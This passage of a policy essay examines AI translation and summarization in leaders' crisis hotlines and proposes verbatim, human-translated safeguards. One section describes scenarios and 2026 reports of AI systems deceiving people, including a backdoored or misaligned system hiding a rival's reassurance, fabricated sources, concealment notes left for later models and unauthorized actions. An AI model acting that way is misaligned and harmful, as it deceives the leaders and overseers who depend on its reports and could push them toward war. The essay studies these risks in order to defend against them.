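A president who saw only summary A would probably discuss how to deter an attack. He might move his ships and send a counter-threat, or not reply at all, since he wouldn't know that Kosygin had asked him anything. Kosygin would then see the ships coming with no explanation. A president who saw only summary B might ask the State Department to draft a considered answer by evening, long after the deadline.

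Johnson, who had the whole message, sent a calm answer and also moved his ships.

The question was also evidence about what Kosygin intended. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 80% of leaders who hoped to avoid intervening would ask for the other side's views, but only 40% of those who had already decided to intervene would. A president who put the risk of intervention at 50% should then lower that estimate to 33% after reading the question. Summary A omits the question, so a president who read only that would stay at 50%. A leader who had decided to intervene might ask just to look reasonable, but the omission still makes the message more frightening.

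This could happen without anyone intending it. An aide who asked a model to list the military threats in the morning's messages could get something like summary A, and one who asked which letters needed an answer could get summary B. Journalists also summarize selectively. In July 1968, JTA's *‘Reader’s Digest’ Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* opened with Soviet pressure on Johnson and an apparent readiness to risk nuclear war.

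A summary would have saved Johnson almost no time. According to the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, the message arrived at 8:52, a translator had a first English version at 9:00, and Johnson received it at 9:05. He approved his reply at 9:30.

### Averages and single messages

Suppose, again using invented rates, that a model drops something important from 1% of routine messages but from 20% of messages whose meaning depends on a condition or a hint. If one message in 50 is of the second kind, the average error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. Officials who had used the model for a year would rightly consider it reliable, even though it could fail on one in five of the messages where accuracy mattered most. The loss of caveats in the financial summaries suggests that real errors may also be concentrated in such messages.

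Finding no invented information in a small test is not very reassuring either. If GPT-5 invented information in 4% of its answers, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no inventions in 75 answers. As with translation, running a second model may not help much, because the models in that study tended to omit the same information.

A busy aide can also leave out something important, so a fair test would compare models with aides working under the pressure of a crisis. The specialists who wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch* were not under that pressure. No public study appears to make this comparison for diplomatic messages. Some researchers have tested models on intelligence work. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) found that older models were poor at helping analysts connect facts across many documents, but it did not test whether the models'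 summaries were faithful.

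## Could an AI system in the channel block the correction?

The translation and summary errors described so far are accidental, but an AI system that someone had tampered with, or that had come to pursue its own goals, could handle routine messages perfectly and fail only on the one that would stop a war. If the same system had also helped produce the intelligence reports that alarmed the leader, it could influence both his fear and the reply he receives from his rival.

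### Accident, tampering and misalignment

In January 2026 the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, posted a message in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, to thank the Maldivian president for his Republic Day wishes. Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, displayed a mistranslation that mentioned anti-India protests, according to NDTV. Relations between the two countries had recently been tense. IANS (2026) reports that users spotted the error and complained. Nothing suggests that the error was intentional. Both texts were public, so anyone who read Dhivehi could compare them, but very few people could make that comparison on a secret channel.

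A hostile state, or a group that wants two other states to fight, might deliberately tamper with the AI system or the material it works from. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites earlier research which warned that adversaries could subvert military decisions by influencing the AI systems involved.

A misaligned system pursues goals its developers and users did not give it, so it could block a correction without any outside enemy being involved. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contains the closest published scenario, a thought experiment about a nuclear command system that displays an ally's confirmations correctly but disregards them in its hidden reasoning, and that recommends a preemptive strike while appearing to urge restraint. The example concerns an ally's message, but a system could discount a rival's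 reassurance in the same way.

All three cases would look much the same to the leader, who would find a message missing or wrong. They differ in how easily testing would reveal the problem. A test in Dhivehi will show that a model is bad at the language, but a system that fails only in a nuclear crisis may pass every test that doesn't closely resemble one, and there are few real crises to build such tests from. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, makes a similar point about training data.

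A model could also be biased against reassurance without any tampering or hidden aim. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Playing a leader is a different task from summarizing a letter, but a model with this tendency might be too quick to dismiss a rival's offer to stand down as a trick when advising a real leader.

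### When one system handles both the alarm and the denial

In 1967 Kosygin could check Johnson's denial about the American carriers against reports from his own ships. If one AI system had sorted those reports and translated Johnson's letter, and that system had been faulty or compromised, the reports and the translation could have agreed and both been wrong.

The earlier stand-down example shows how much this could matter. In that example, which used invented numbers, 70% of peaceful states and 10% of attackers would send their bombers home where the leader could count them. Seeing the bombers go home lowered his estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 12.5%.

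Now suppose that the rival stands down but a system hides both his message and the satellite pictures that would confirm it. The leader trusts the channel, so he concludes that the bombers have stayed where they were. He would expect that from 90% of attackers and 30% of peaceful states:

odds = 1 × 0.90/0.30 = 3, so belief in attack = 3/4 = 75%

The silence misled him because he trusted the channel. If he had known that the system would hide any stand-down, he would have learned nothing from the silence and stayed at 50%.

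A leader who distrusts the channel has a different problem. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that the system would show him a stand-down whatever the rival did, and an 80% chance that it is honest. He then sees a stand-down, and it is real:

chance of seeing it if no attack is coming = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76

chance of seeing it if an attack is coming = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

odds = 0.28/0.76 ≈ 0.37, so belief in attack = 0.28/(0.28 + 0.76) ≈ 27%

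The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a leader whom somebody has already made 95% sure of an attack.

| What happens to a real stand-down | Belief in attack, starting from 50% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives, and the leader trusts the channel | 12.5% | 73% |
| The system hides it, and the leader trusts the channel | 75% | 98% |
| It arrives, but the leader suspects a 20% chance of fabrication | 27% | 87.5% |

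As assumed earlier, a leader should strike first only if the chance of attack is above half. Suppression raises the undecided leader's estimate of that chance from well below half to well above it. Suspicion leaves his estimate below half, but by a smaller margin.

A hostile state might therefore do some harm without tampering with the system, by convincing the leader that an AI in the channel was unreliable. The leader would then give less weight to every true reassurance.

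The danger grows when the AI system also supplies the alarm. Suppose an intelligence report of a coming attack would appear 80% of the time before a real attack and 20% of the time otherwise. The report has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the missing stand-down has a ratio of 3. A leader who starts at even odds and treats the two signals as independent multiplies their ratios, gets odds of 12 to 1 and is 92% sure of an attack.

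But suppose there is a 10% chance that one compromised system would raise the alarm and hide the stand-down whether or not an attack is coming. The chance of what he sees is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.748 if an attack is coming, and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.154 if it isn't. He should be only 83% sure that an attack is coming. With that 10% doubt, further evidence from the same system should never take him above 91%, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.1, or 10.

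### Two impersonations

People have already posed as foreign ministers to deceive governments. On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, telephoned President Asif Ali Zardari of Pakistan. According to Dawn, Zardari's staff put the call through without the usual checks because of the tension. Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against those behind the attack.

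Many people in the president's office concluded that India was preparing for war. The Pakistani air force went on its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. One security official talked of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border.

The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he told her that he had not called Zardari. The caller had also tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped him. Things were calmer by late Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the hoax. Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, was visiting Delhi and had spoken cordially with Mukherjee by telephone on the evening of the hoax. The Pakistani government sent a plane to bring him home early. Dawn does not report whether anyone asked him what Mukherjee had said before sending it.

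Knowing Mukherjee personally didn't help Zardari expose the caller either. The two had talked in Islamabad that May, according to Mukherjee's *Statement by External Affairs Minister* (2008).

*India dismisses hoax call claim* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2008) reports that Pakistan's information minister said the call came from "a verified official phone number" at the Indian foreign ministry. Indian officials denied this and hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID. A year later, Dawn identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant jailed in Pakistan for the killing of the journalist Daniel Pearl. In NDTV's summary of that account, Sheikh used a mobile phone and wanted to increase tension between the two countries. If the account is right, one prisoner manipulated the threat perception of a nuclear-armed state.

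AI has since made voices easier to fake. In mid-June 2025 an unknown person posed as the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, on the messaging app Signal. The targets included three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*. At least two people received voicemails. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) reports that the cable, dated 3 July, said the impostor used AI-generated text and voice messages. The impostor was probably seeking information or access to accounts, according to KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*, so this was closer to espionage or fraud than to an attempt to start a crisis.

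People outside the official channels carried out both deceptions. An outsider has to win the recipient's trust or get past his staff. An AI translator inside a channel would already be trusted, and it could alter the real sender's message, so checking the caller's identity would not help.

### What developers and institutes reported in 2026

Several reports from 2026 describe models that misled the people using or testing them. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* summarizes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed. In one, a model that couldn't find some financial figures made them up and attributed them to a legitimate source. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions for later versions on how to conceal mistakes or odd behavior. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*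 reports that a British safety evaluation found that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorized actions online.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, collected nearly 700 apparent cases of such behavior between October 2025 and March 2026. Common Dreams' *'Caught Red-Handed'* reports that the number rose almost fivefold over the period. But the cases came from users' posts on X, so they don't show how common the behavior is. The rise may also partly reflect more people using AI agents or posting about them.

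Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) quotes a researcher who predicted that if developers kept making models much smarter, those smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

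Most of the deceptions these reports describe in detail seem to have served a narrow purpose, such as finishing a task or hiding a failure, which is far from planning to start a war. But a model that invents a source when it can't find one could also add invented statements to a rival's letter.

### What the scenario requires

An AI system would need four things to block a correction: the right position, the ability to mislead convincingly, a motive, and enough time before anyone noticed. The closest official analysis is in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The report covers "decision sabotage within major governments", in which a model uses its influence over what decision-makers read to steer important government actions. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it also said that, apart from AI developers themselves, governments are the source of most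 of the remaining risk.

Of the scenario's requirements, governments most directly control where AI is used. No leaders' hotline is known to use AI, and Anthropic expected governments to adopt it cautiously and counted that caution as moderate protection. But an intelligence service might use models to sort reports long before any government allowed them on a hotline. The full scenario requires one system, or several with the same flaw, in both the intelligence service and the hotline.

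AI systems already have some of the capability needed to block a correction. Any good model can write a plausible but false summary. It would be much harder to recognize the decisive message and keep the falsehood consistent with satellite pictures, news broadcasts and the rival's next letter. Anthropic judged in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 struggled with subtlety, but warned that its findings might not apply to stronger models, which developers have since built.

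The evidence is weakest for the motive. Anthropic found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had consistent hidden goals, and considered this "largely sufficient to rule out risk", because steering a government would take frequent actions in many situations. That argument is weaker in a crisis that has already begun, since hiding a single message might be enough. But a model that misbehaved only occasionally would have to do so at exactly the right moment, and skillfully.

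A hostile state has a more obvious motive to block a correction than a model does, so tampering seems a more plausible cause than a model's own aims, at least for now. Anthropic said it was difficult to rule out backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model to appear only in certain circumstances. It had seen no successful attack of this kind and thought one unlikely to succeed, but it knew too little about how governments use its models to test for one realistically.

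Anthropic rated monitoring outside the company as weak protection, but it thought operators would still have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy or inexplicable recommendations.

There appears to be no public case of an AI system accidentally or deliberately altering or hiding a message between leaders on an official channel. Governments would probably keep such a case secret, and they may not yet have put an AI system in a position to do this, so the lack of cases is only modest evidence of safety.

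### Would anyone notice in time?

Human interpreters would make it harder for an AI system to block the correction. In 1967 Llewellyn Thompson checked the translation of Kosygin's threat against the Russian text, and a similar check would quickly expose an altered translation. But an interpreter can't check a message that never reaches him, and he is unlikely to know whether the intelligence reports the leader receives are true.

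Haste makes the interpreter less reliable too. Messmer warns that people may have too little time or information to challenge an AI system's mistake. She notes that American Patriot air defenses shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite human supervision. Her counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 decided that a warning of five American missiles was false. He doubted that the United States would attack with only five, and he knew the warning system was new. Neither reason came from the system itself, and an aide who gets all his information from one system would have fewer such reasons to doubt it.

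Governments also have embassies and friends abroad. These worked in 2008, when Rice's call reached the real Mukherjee, but calm took about a day to return. Such contacts can also add to the confusion. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which draws on leaked American cables, reports that an official at the Indian foreign ministry told American diplomats on 1 December that Mukherjee had called Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted her later that day, and she corrected herself on 3 December. The American ambassador suspected that she had seen talking points prepared for a possible call and had assumed the call took place.

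An embassy may also receive the news early but not get it to the leader in time, as seems to have happened with the *Liberty* in 1967.

Perhaps the best protection against a blocked correction is that the other government can write again. When Johnson passed on false news that the firing in Syria had stopped, Kosygin contradicted him five minutes later. An AI system that hid a rival leader's message would soon have to hide his follow-up questions too, or invent answers to them. Each new message would make the deception harder to sustain, and a leader who got no reply would probably try an embassy or make a public statement.

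Governments that often ignore each other are less likely to notice when an AI system blocks a message. If a system hid an American reassurance from Chinese leaders, officials in Washington might take the silence for another refused call. Two governments would also be a weaker check on each other if both relied on the same company's model, though this seems unlikely for the United States and China.

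These obstacles make a lasting deception improbable when leaders have a day to spare, but they give much less protection when leaders have only a few minutes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that shorter decision times in AI-assisted militaries could undermine hotline calls, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that a race to build advanced AI will leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Pakistan's leaders had a day in 2008 because they had received no report of an incoming attack. If a false report of an Indian missile launch had followed the hoax call, they might have had to decide how to respond before Rice could reach Mukherjee.

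## Should a crisis channel be kept verbatim and free of AI, and how?

The simplest way to stop an AI system from changing a message between leaders is to keep it out of the channel. Under a strict rule, no AI could process the message after the sender approved it and before the other leader received it. People would do all the translating, and the leader would not receive a machine summary. A more moderate rule would let AI check the finished human translation, as long as everyone could see which comments came from a machine.

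No government or international agreement appears to have adopted either rule for a leaders' hotline.

### The arguments for each rule

The obvious argument for the strict rule is fidelity, since machine translations can contain serious errors that even bilingual readers miss.

A better argument for excluding AI is that it keeps the channel independent of intelligence reports. A leader can check a rival's reassurance against his own intelligence reports, but only if the same fault can't affect both. Intelligence services will probably use more AI to sort their reports, so people should handle the messages without it. The strict rule also helps honest senders, because a leader will give a reassurance less weight if he suspects that an AI system fabricated it. An enemy would find it harder to plant that suspicion if the leader knew that no AI had handled the message.

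Supporters of the moderate rule can point to speed, the shortage of linguists and human error. Speed is the weakest argument, because hotline messages are usually short. American translators were sometimes slow in 1967, but they had Kosygin's ultimatum in English within minutes. The shortage of linguists matters more, because a machine translation is much better than none if a government can't find anyone at night who reads the language.

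Correcting human mistakes doesn't always require AI. Ordinary software that compares two texts would have caught Nixon's misquotation of Brezhnev in 1973.

Few people have argued for either rule directly. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), a workshop report on a new kind of hotline, comes closest to the strict position. It says messages should arrive with "no missing words, no erroneous spellings, no erroneous translations", and compares such errors to those introduced by smartphone autocorrect. The design assumes human translators but doesn't forbid machine translation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article that urged armed forces to hire more linguists also leans toward the strict position. Slunkin, who expects AI to replace written translators within a few years, would presumably allow more than the moderate rule does.

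Governments' pledges about AI and nuclear weapons cover who gives the order to use the weapons, not how leaders' messages are handled in a crisis. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi reached a broader agreement in 2026. A president could keep such a pledge and still order an attack because a machine had mistranslated a rival's letter.

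When a message is short and the government has translators for its language, the strict rule against AI seems worth its small drawbacks until the leader has read a human translation. After that, translators could safely ask an AI specific questions, such as whether the Russian text mentions military action, if the AI ran on a separate computer and couldn't alter the text.

### Four ways a channel can fail

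Most published proposals for protecting hotlines deal with other dangers. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a report for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes four ways a crisis channel can fail and suggests countermeasures.

| Failure | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed rules about what messages mean | The US–Russian military line in Syria | Shared norms, such as answering at any hour and avoiding escalatory language |
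| Threats or deliberate silence | China's view that better communication must wait for better security conditions | The same norms, with regular practice and advance notice of events such as missile tests |
| AI impersonation | A fake video of the mayor of Kyiv | Biometric checks on the sender |
| Electromagnetic pulse or cyberattack | Sabotage that causes a blackout in a crisis | A hardened network with many routes |

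According to Steins, Russian officers in Syria began using the line for vague threats, so each side doubted the other's messages. Before one attack, the Russians warned the Americans to leave a position. The Americans replied that they were staying, but the Russians misread their intent, attacked anyway and suffered dozens of casualties. Verbatim delivery wouldn't have prevented this, because the problem was how each side interpreted the other's words.

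Steins also compares four kinds of biometric check. Iris scans offer high security and a low risk of misuse, but rival states would find it harder to agree on them than on fingerprints. Voiceprints would be easy to adopt, but Steins gives them only medium security and a high risk of misuse. That is a serious weakness against software that imitates voices. Steins rates facial recognition as medium on all counts.

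A biometric check shows who operated the sending device, but not whether the recipient's translation is right. *Securing the Signal* treats AI only as a tool for impersonation. Governments might also refuse to give an enemy their leader's iris pattern. If they kept the pattern to themselves, the recipient would have to trust the result reported by the sender's equipment.

### The Geneva exercise

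The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes an exercise the institute held in Geneva on 18 February 2026, where diplomats, policy experts and engineers practiced communicating when channels fail. The scenario involved four fictional countries with nuclear weapons and began with damage to undersea cables that cut off the internet and secure military communications. More systems failed over several turns, and the players had to act on incomplete and unreliable information.

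They found it increasingly hard to tell deception from technical failure, and the difference could decide whether they responded with diplomacy or force. They considered reaching each other through social media and public speeches, but these also had credibility problems. Go-betweens and diplomats could help confirm that a message was genuine, but might take too long.

These findings are preliminary, and the institute is promoting a hotline designed for this kind of outage. No second group played the same crisis with working communications, so the exercise can't show how much difference a better channel would have made. It also doesn't seem to have included AI translation, but a mistranslation would cause similar confusion, because a leader who reads an unexpected threat has to work out whether the rival meant it, a translator got it wrong or somebody tampered with it.

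Participants recommended cryptographic checks at every stage. These checks can show whether anyone altered the message in transit, so the leader has fewer explanations to consider.

### CATALINK

CATALINK, the hotline the institute is promoting, would carry text between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. It would add to existing hotlines rather than replace them. It has three parts.

- The Puck is a small computer that sends short texts and possibly images. Its design is public down to the processor, so each government could inspect it and have it built in a factory it trusts. The core of its operating system comes with a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification requires.
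- The Broker connects the Puck to whichever network is working.
- The Resilient Omnifrequency Crisis Communications System (ROCCS) is a backup mesh network, in which each station can pass messages to others and route them around damage. The designers thought stations at sea would be the most likely to survive. ROCCS would carry encrypted traffic constantly, so an eavesdropper couldn't tell when leaders were talking.

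Governments would exchange secret keys in person before any crisis. The Puck would use a key both to hide the message and to calculate a short authentication tag from it:

tag = *f*(key, encrypted message)

The recipient's Puck repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. The cipher on the 1963 line had no such check. With a 128-bit tag, someone without the key would have a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing the new tag.

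The Nautilus Institute report estimates that starting the Puck, writing and sending a message, and having a person translate it at the other end would take about ten minutes in the best case. Governments could save time by agreeing on some messages in advance and storing their translations. They could also agree on distress codes to warn that someone may have compromised the system. A read receipt would go back only after the recipient's Puck had decrypted the message, but the receipt wouldn't show that the leader had seen it.

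The Puck's simple hardware would keep AI off the device itself, since one gigabyte of memory is far too little to run a leading language model. But an aide could still copy the text into a laptop on the same desk.

CATALINK also faces political obstacles. According to an analysis published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), Beijing usually prefers private, direct talks with one other government when it is worried about escalation. A shared network of nine states might not appeal to it. Wehsener and Mishra (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications*, report that experts at a London workshop suggested updating existing lines first, including the one between the Indian and Pakistani foreign secretaries. Some of the experts thought a system like CATALINK might be more useful to military commanders than to leaders.

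The 2020 plan for CATALINK estimated $10–12 million for a first Puck and $18–22 million for two years of work on the network. In March 2026 the institute still called CATALINK a blueprint. Governments rarely rebuild hotlines. Ruhl's *Call Me Maybe*, the Founders Pledge review, counts only three full technical updates to the Moscow–Washington line in 59 years.

Ruhl also makes a rough calculation of what a hotline that survives an attack might be worth. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, and that one such war in five grows from a million deaths to a billion. If the hotline cut that one-in-five risk from 20% to 19.98%, it would save about 2,000 lives a year on average:

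0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million ≈ 2,000

All these numbers are guesses, and Ruhl admits that nobody knows whether hotlines reduce escalation at all. But the calculation shows why even a tiny effect could justify spending tens of millions.

### Acknowledging a message without answering it

Christian Ruhl has also proposed a text-only line between the United States and China. Unlike a call on the defense telephone link, a text would arrive without Beijing's agreement, and the officer on duty would only have to acknowledge it, not reply.

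If both governments agreed beforehand that an acknowledgement means only "message received", a junior Chinese officer could send one without seeming to speak for China. This would suit the Chinese military, which needs approval from Beijing for everything it says, a researcher at the Asia Society told Semafor. The Americans would then know the line was working, which the players in Geneva often couldn't tell.

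They wouldn't know whether anyone important had read the message or would act on it, as they found when they radioed about the seized drone in 2016. With separate receipts from the device, the duty officer and the leader's office, the sender would know how far his message had got. The governments would still need to authorize someone to answer. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told the Geneva workshop that even a very resilient line will fail if one side hesitates to respond.

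### One message through a protected procedure

In a hypothetical crisis, Russian bombers have taken off and Washington fears an attack. Moscow sends a message of about 100 words, including the sentence *Nashi samolyoty dolzhny vernutsya na bazy k 18:00*, about the aircraft returning to base by 6 p.m. The table shows how a protected procedure might handle the message, with rough estimates of the delays.

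| Step | What it guards against | Added delay | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | A forged or altered message | Seconds | A lie from the real sender |
| Verbatim delivery | A summary or translation that replaces the original | A minute or two | Bad drafting in Moscow |
| Two independent human translations | One translator's mistake or dishonesty | About 10 minutes if both work at once | A phrase that both misread |
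| Comparison of the translations | A doubtful word that nobody questions | 2–5 minutes | Mistakes that both translators made |
| Original and translations in front of the president | Advisors who drop a condition or a question | Almost none | A wrong theory about Moscow's motives |
| Read-back to Moscow | A misunderstanding that survived translation | 20–40 minutes | A sender who wants to stay vague |
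| Confirmation by a second route | A fault or traitor in the main channel | Minutes to many hours | A lie that Moscow repeats on both routes |

Authentication comes before translation because translating a forgery wastes time and may frighten people, as the hoax call to President Zardari did in 2008. A Russian prankster later fooled the Polish president, Andrzej Duda, by posing as the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. The tag on a CATALINK message would show that it came from a device with Moscow's key, and a password and a physical security key would help show that the right person was using the device.

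The two translators should work in separate rooms, without seeing each other's drafts or using AI tools. Suppose each makes a serious error in 2% of messages. If a tenth of those errors come from phrases that mislead both translators in the same way, both will make the same error in 0.2% of messages, or one in 500. Comparing the drafts should catch most of the other errors. A third translator would catch few of the shared errors, so asking Moscow what it meant would be more useful.

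In this case the translators disagree about *dolzhny*, the plural of *dolzhen*. One writes that the aircraft "must return" by 18:00, and the other that they "are due to return". "Must return" could mean that nobody has given the order yet. Because the Russian allows either reading, the president should see both, with the word marked in the original. He can't read Russian, but anyone in the room who does can check it, as Thompson did in 1967.

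The Americans then write back in their own words: "We understand that you have already ordered your bombers home and that they will all land by 18:00 Moscow time. Is that correct?" Moscow answers that it has given the order, but that it meant 18:00 in Washington. Both translators had correctly written "18:00", so comparing their work could not have revealed the problem. Without the read-back, the Americans would have seen bombers still in the air hours after they expected them to land, and might have concluded that Moscow had lied. Air traffic controllers have pilots repeat instructions for a similar reason, but here it is better to rephrase the message, because copying it would only check that the text arrived intact.

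For the second route, the Russian ambassador could telephone the State Department and read out a short code calculated from the Russian text. If the American copy produces the same code, the two texts almost certainly match. The United States could also check by satellite that the bombers land, provided that the AI system handling the message doesn't also interpret the pictures.

A second route may need improvisation. Geographical quotes an American who heard nothing from Beijing for more than 12 hours, so he tracked down his Chinese counterpart, who was visiting Argentina, and had a phone taken to him at a barbecue. The American asked his counterpart to tell China's leaders to take the Americans' call.

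The president would have a compared translation after about 15 minutes and Moscow's clarification within an hour. That would have been fast enough for Kosygin's ultimatum in 1967 but would be too slow after an accidental launch, since an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. For such cases the two sides would need short messages translated in advance, such as Steins's example, "No launch detected". In any emergency, the president should see the first translation as soon as it is ready, clearly labeled as unchecked.

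### AI before and after the channel

The channel can deliver a leader's message exactly even if an AI system helped write it. A drafter in Moscow might ask a model to make a message firmer or more polite, and the model might remove a condition the leader wanted. Recipients can't reliably tell whether a model wrote a 100-word note. The best protection is for the sending leader to read and approve the final text in his own language.

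Advisors may also use AI after the message arrives. An aide who has the full Russian text and two good translations can still paste one into a chatbot and ask what Moscow really wants. A government could forbid this for hotline messages, or require staff to label any machine analysis and attach the original message. The label would help only if people noticed it, and even then a confident answer from a machine could influence the president's advisors.

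Leaders and their staff may also avoid the official channel. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022), secure systems are often so old that senior leaders text each other on commercial apps. Wehsener and Mishra report that back channels sometimes run on WhatsApp and Signal, usually on personal phones. Trump said he had given the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, a direct phone number in case of difficulties. A leader who texts a rival in another language may use the phone's translation software. A protected channel therefore has to be quick and easy enough that leaders don't prefer their phones.

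### A partner who ignores the rule

Each government translates the messages it receives, so it can follow the strict rule for those messages whatever its rival does. It can't control how the rival handles the messages sent to it, but it can reduce the risk of error by writing short sentences, giving units and time zones, and avoiding idioms and double negatives. It could also attach its own translation, clearly marked as a courtesy, for the recipient's staff to compare with theirs.

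Neither government would let the other search its leader's offices for AI, so an agreement to ban it would be very hard to verify. A read-back is more practical because it tests whether the recipient has understood the message, however it was translated. But the recipient has to be willing to answer, and Beijing often hasn't been.

Rehearsals could provide some evidence of compliance. Each side might send practice messages containing phrases that machines often mistranslate, and ask the other to explain them. In the test by Zouhar and colleagues, the best model's translations satisfied the test's rules for about 40% of difficult passages, while human translations did so at least 90% of the time. If those rates held for five separate practice phrases, a machine would get all five right about 1% of the time, and a person who passed 95% of them would do so about 77% of the time. However, people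 had chosen those passages because models failed on them, and newer models may do better. A government could also pass by having a linguist correct the machine's work before answering, though that would be less worrying than relying on the machine alone.

Ruhl suggests an experiment in which players in a simulated nuclear crisis are randomly assigned to groups with or without a working hotline. Governments or researchers could adapt it to test AI by giving every group a hotline, varying whether people or machines translate the messages, and comparing how often players misunderstand each other or escalate. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

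The United States and China could discuss the rule while they work out how their new AI-incident channel will operate. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two governments can keep a dialogue going if it meets regularly, stays narrow and offers something useful to both. A joint translation exercise would be narrow enough, and neither side would have to reveal much about its forces. But *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* warns that existing channels lack people with the expertise to describe and assess an AI accident. Linguists on the new channel may need help with technical terms, and it would be better to get that help from AI specialists in the room than from a machine.
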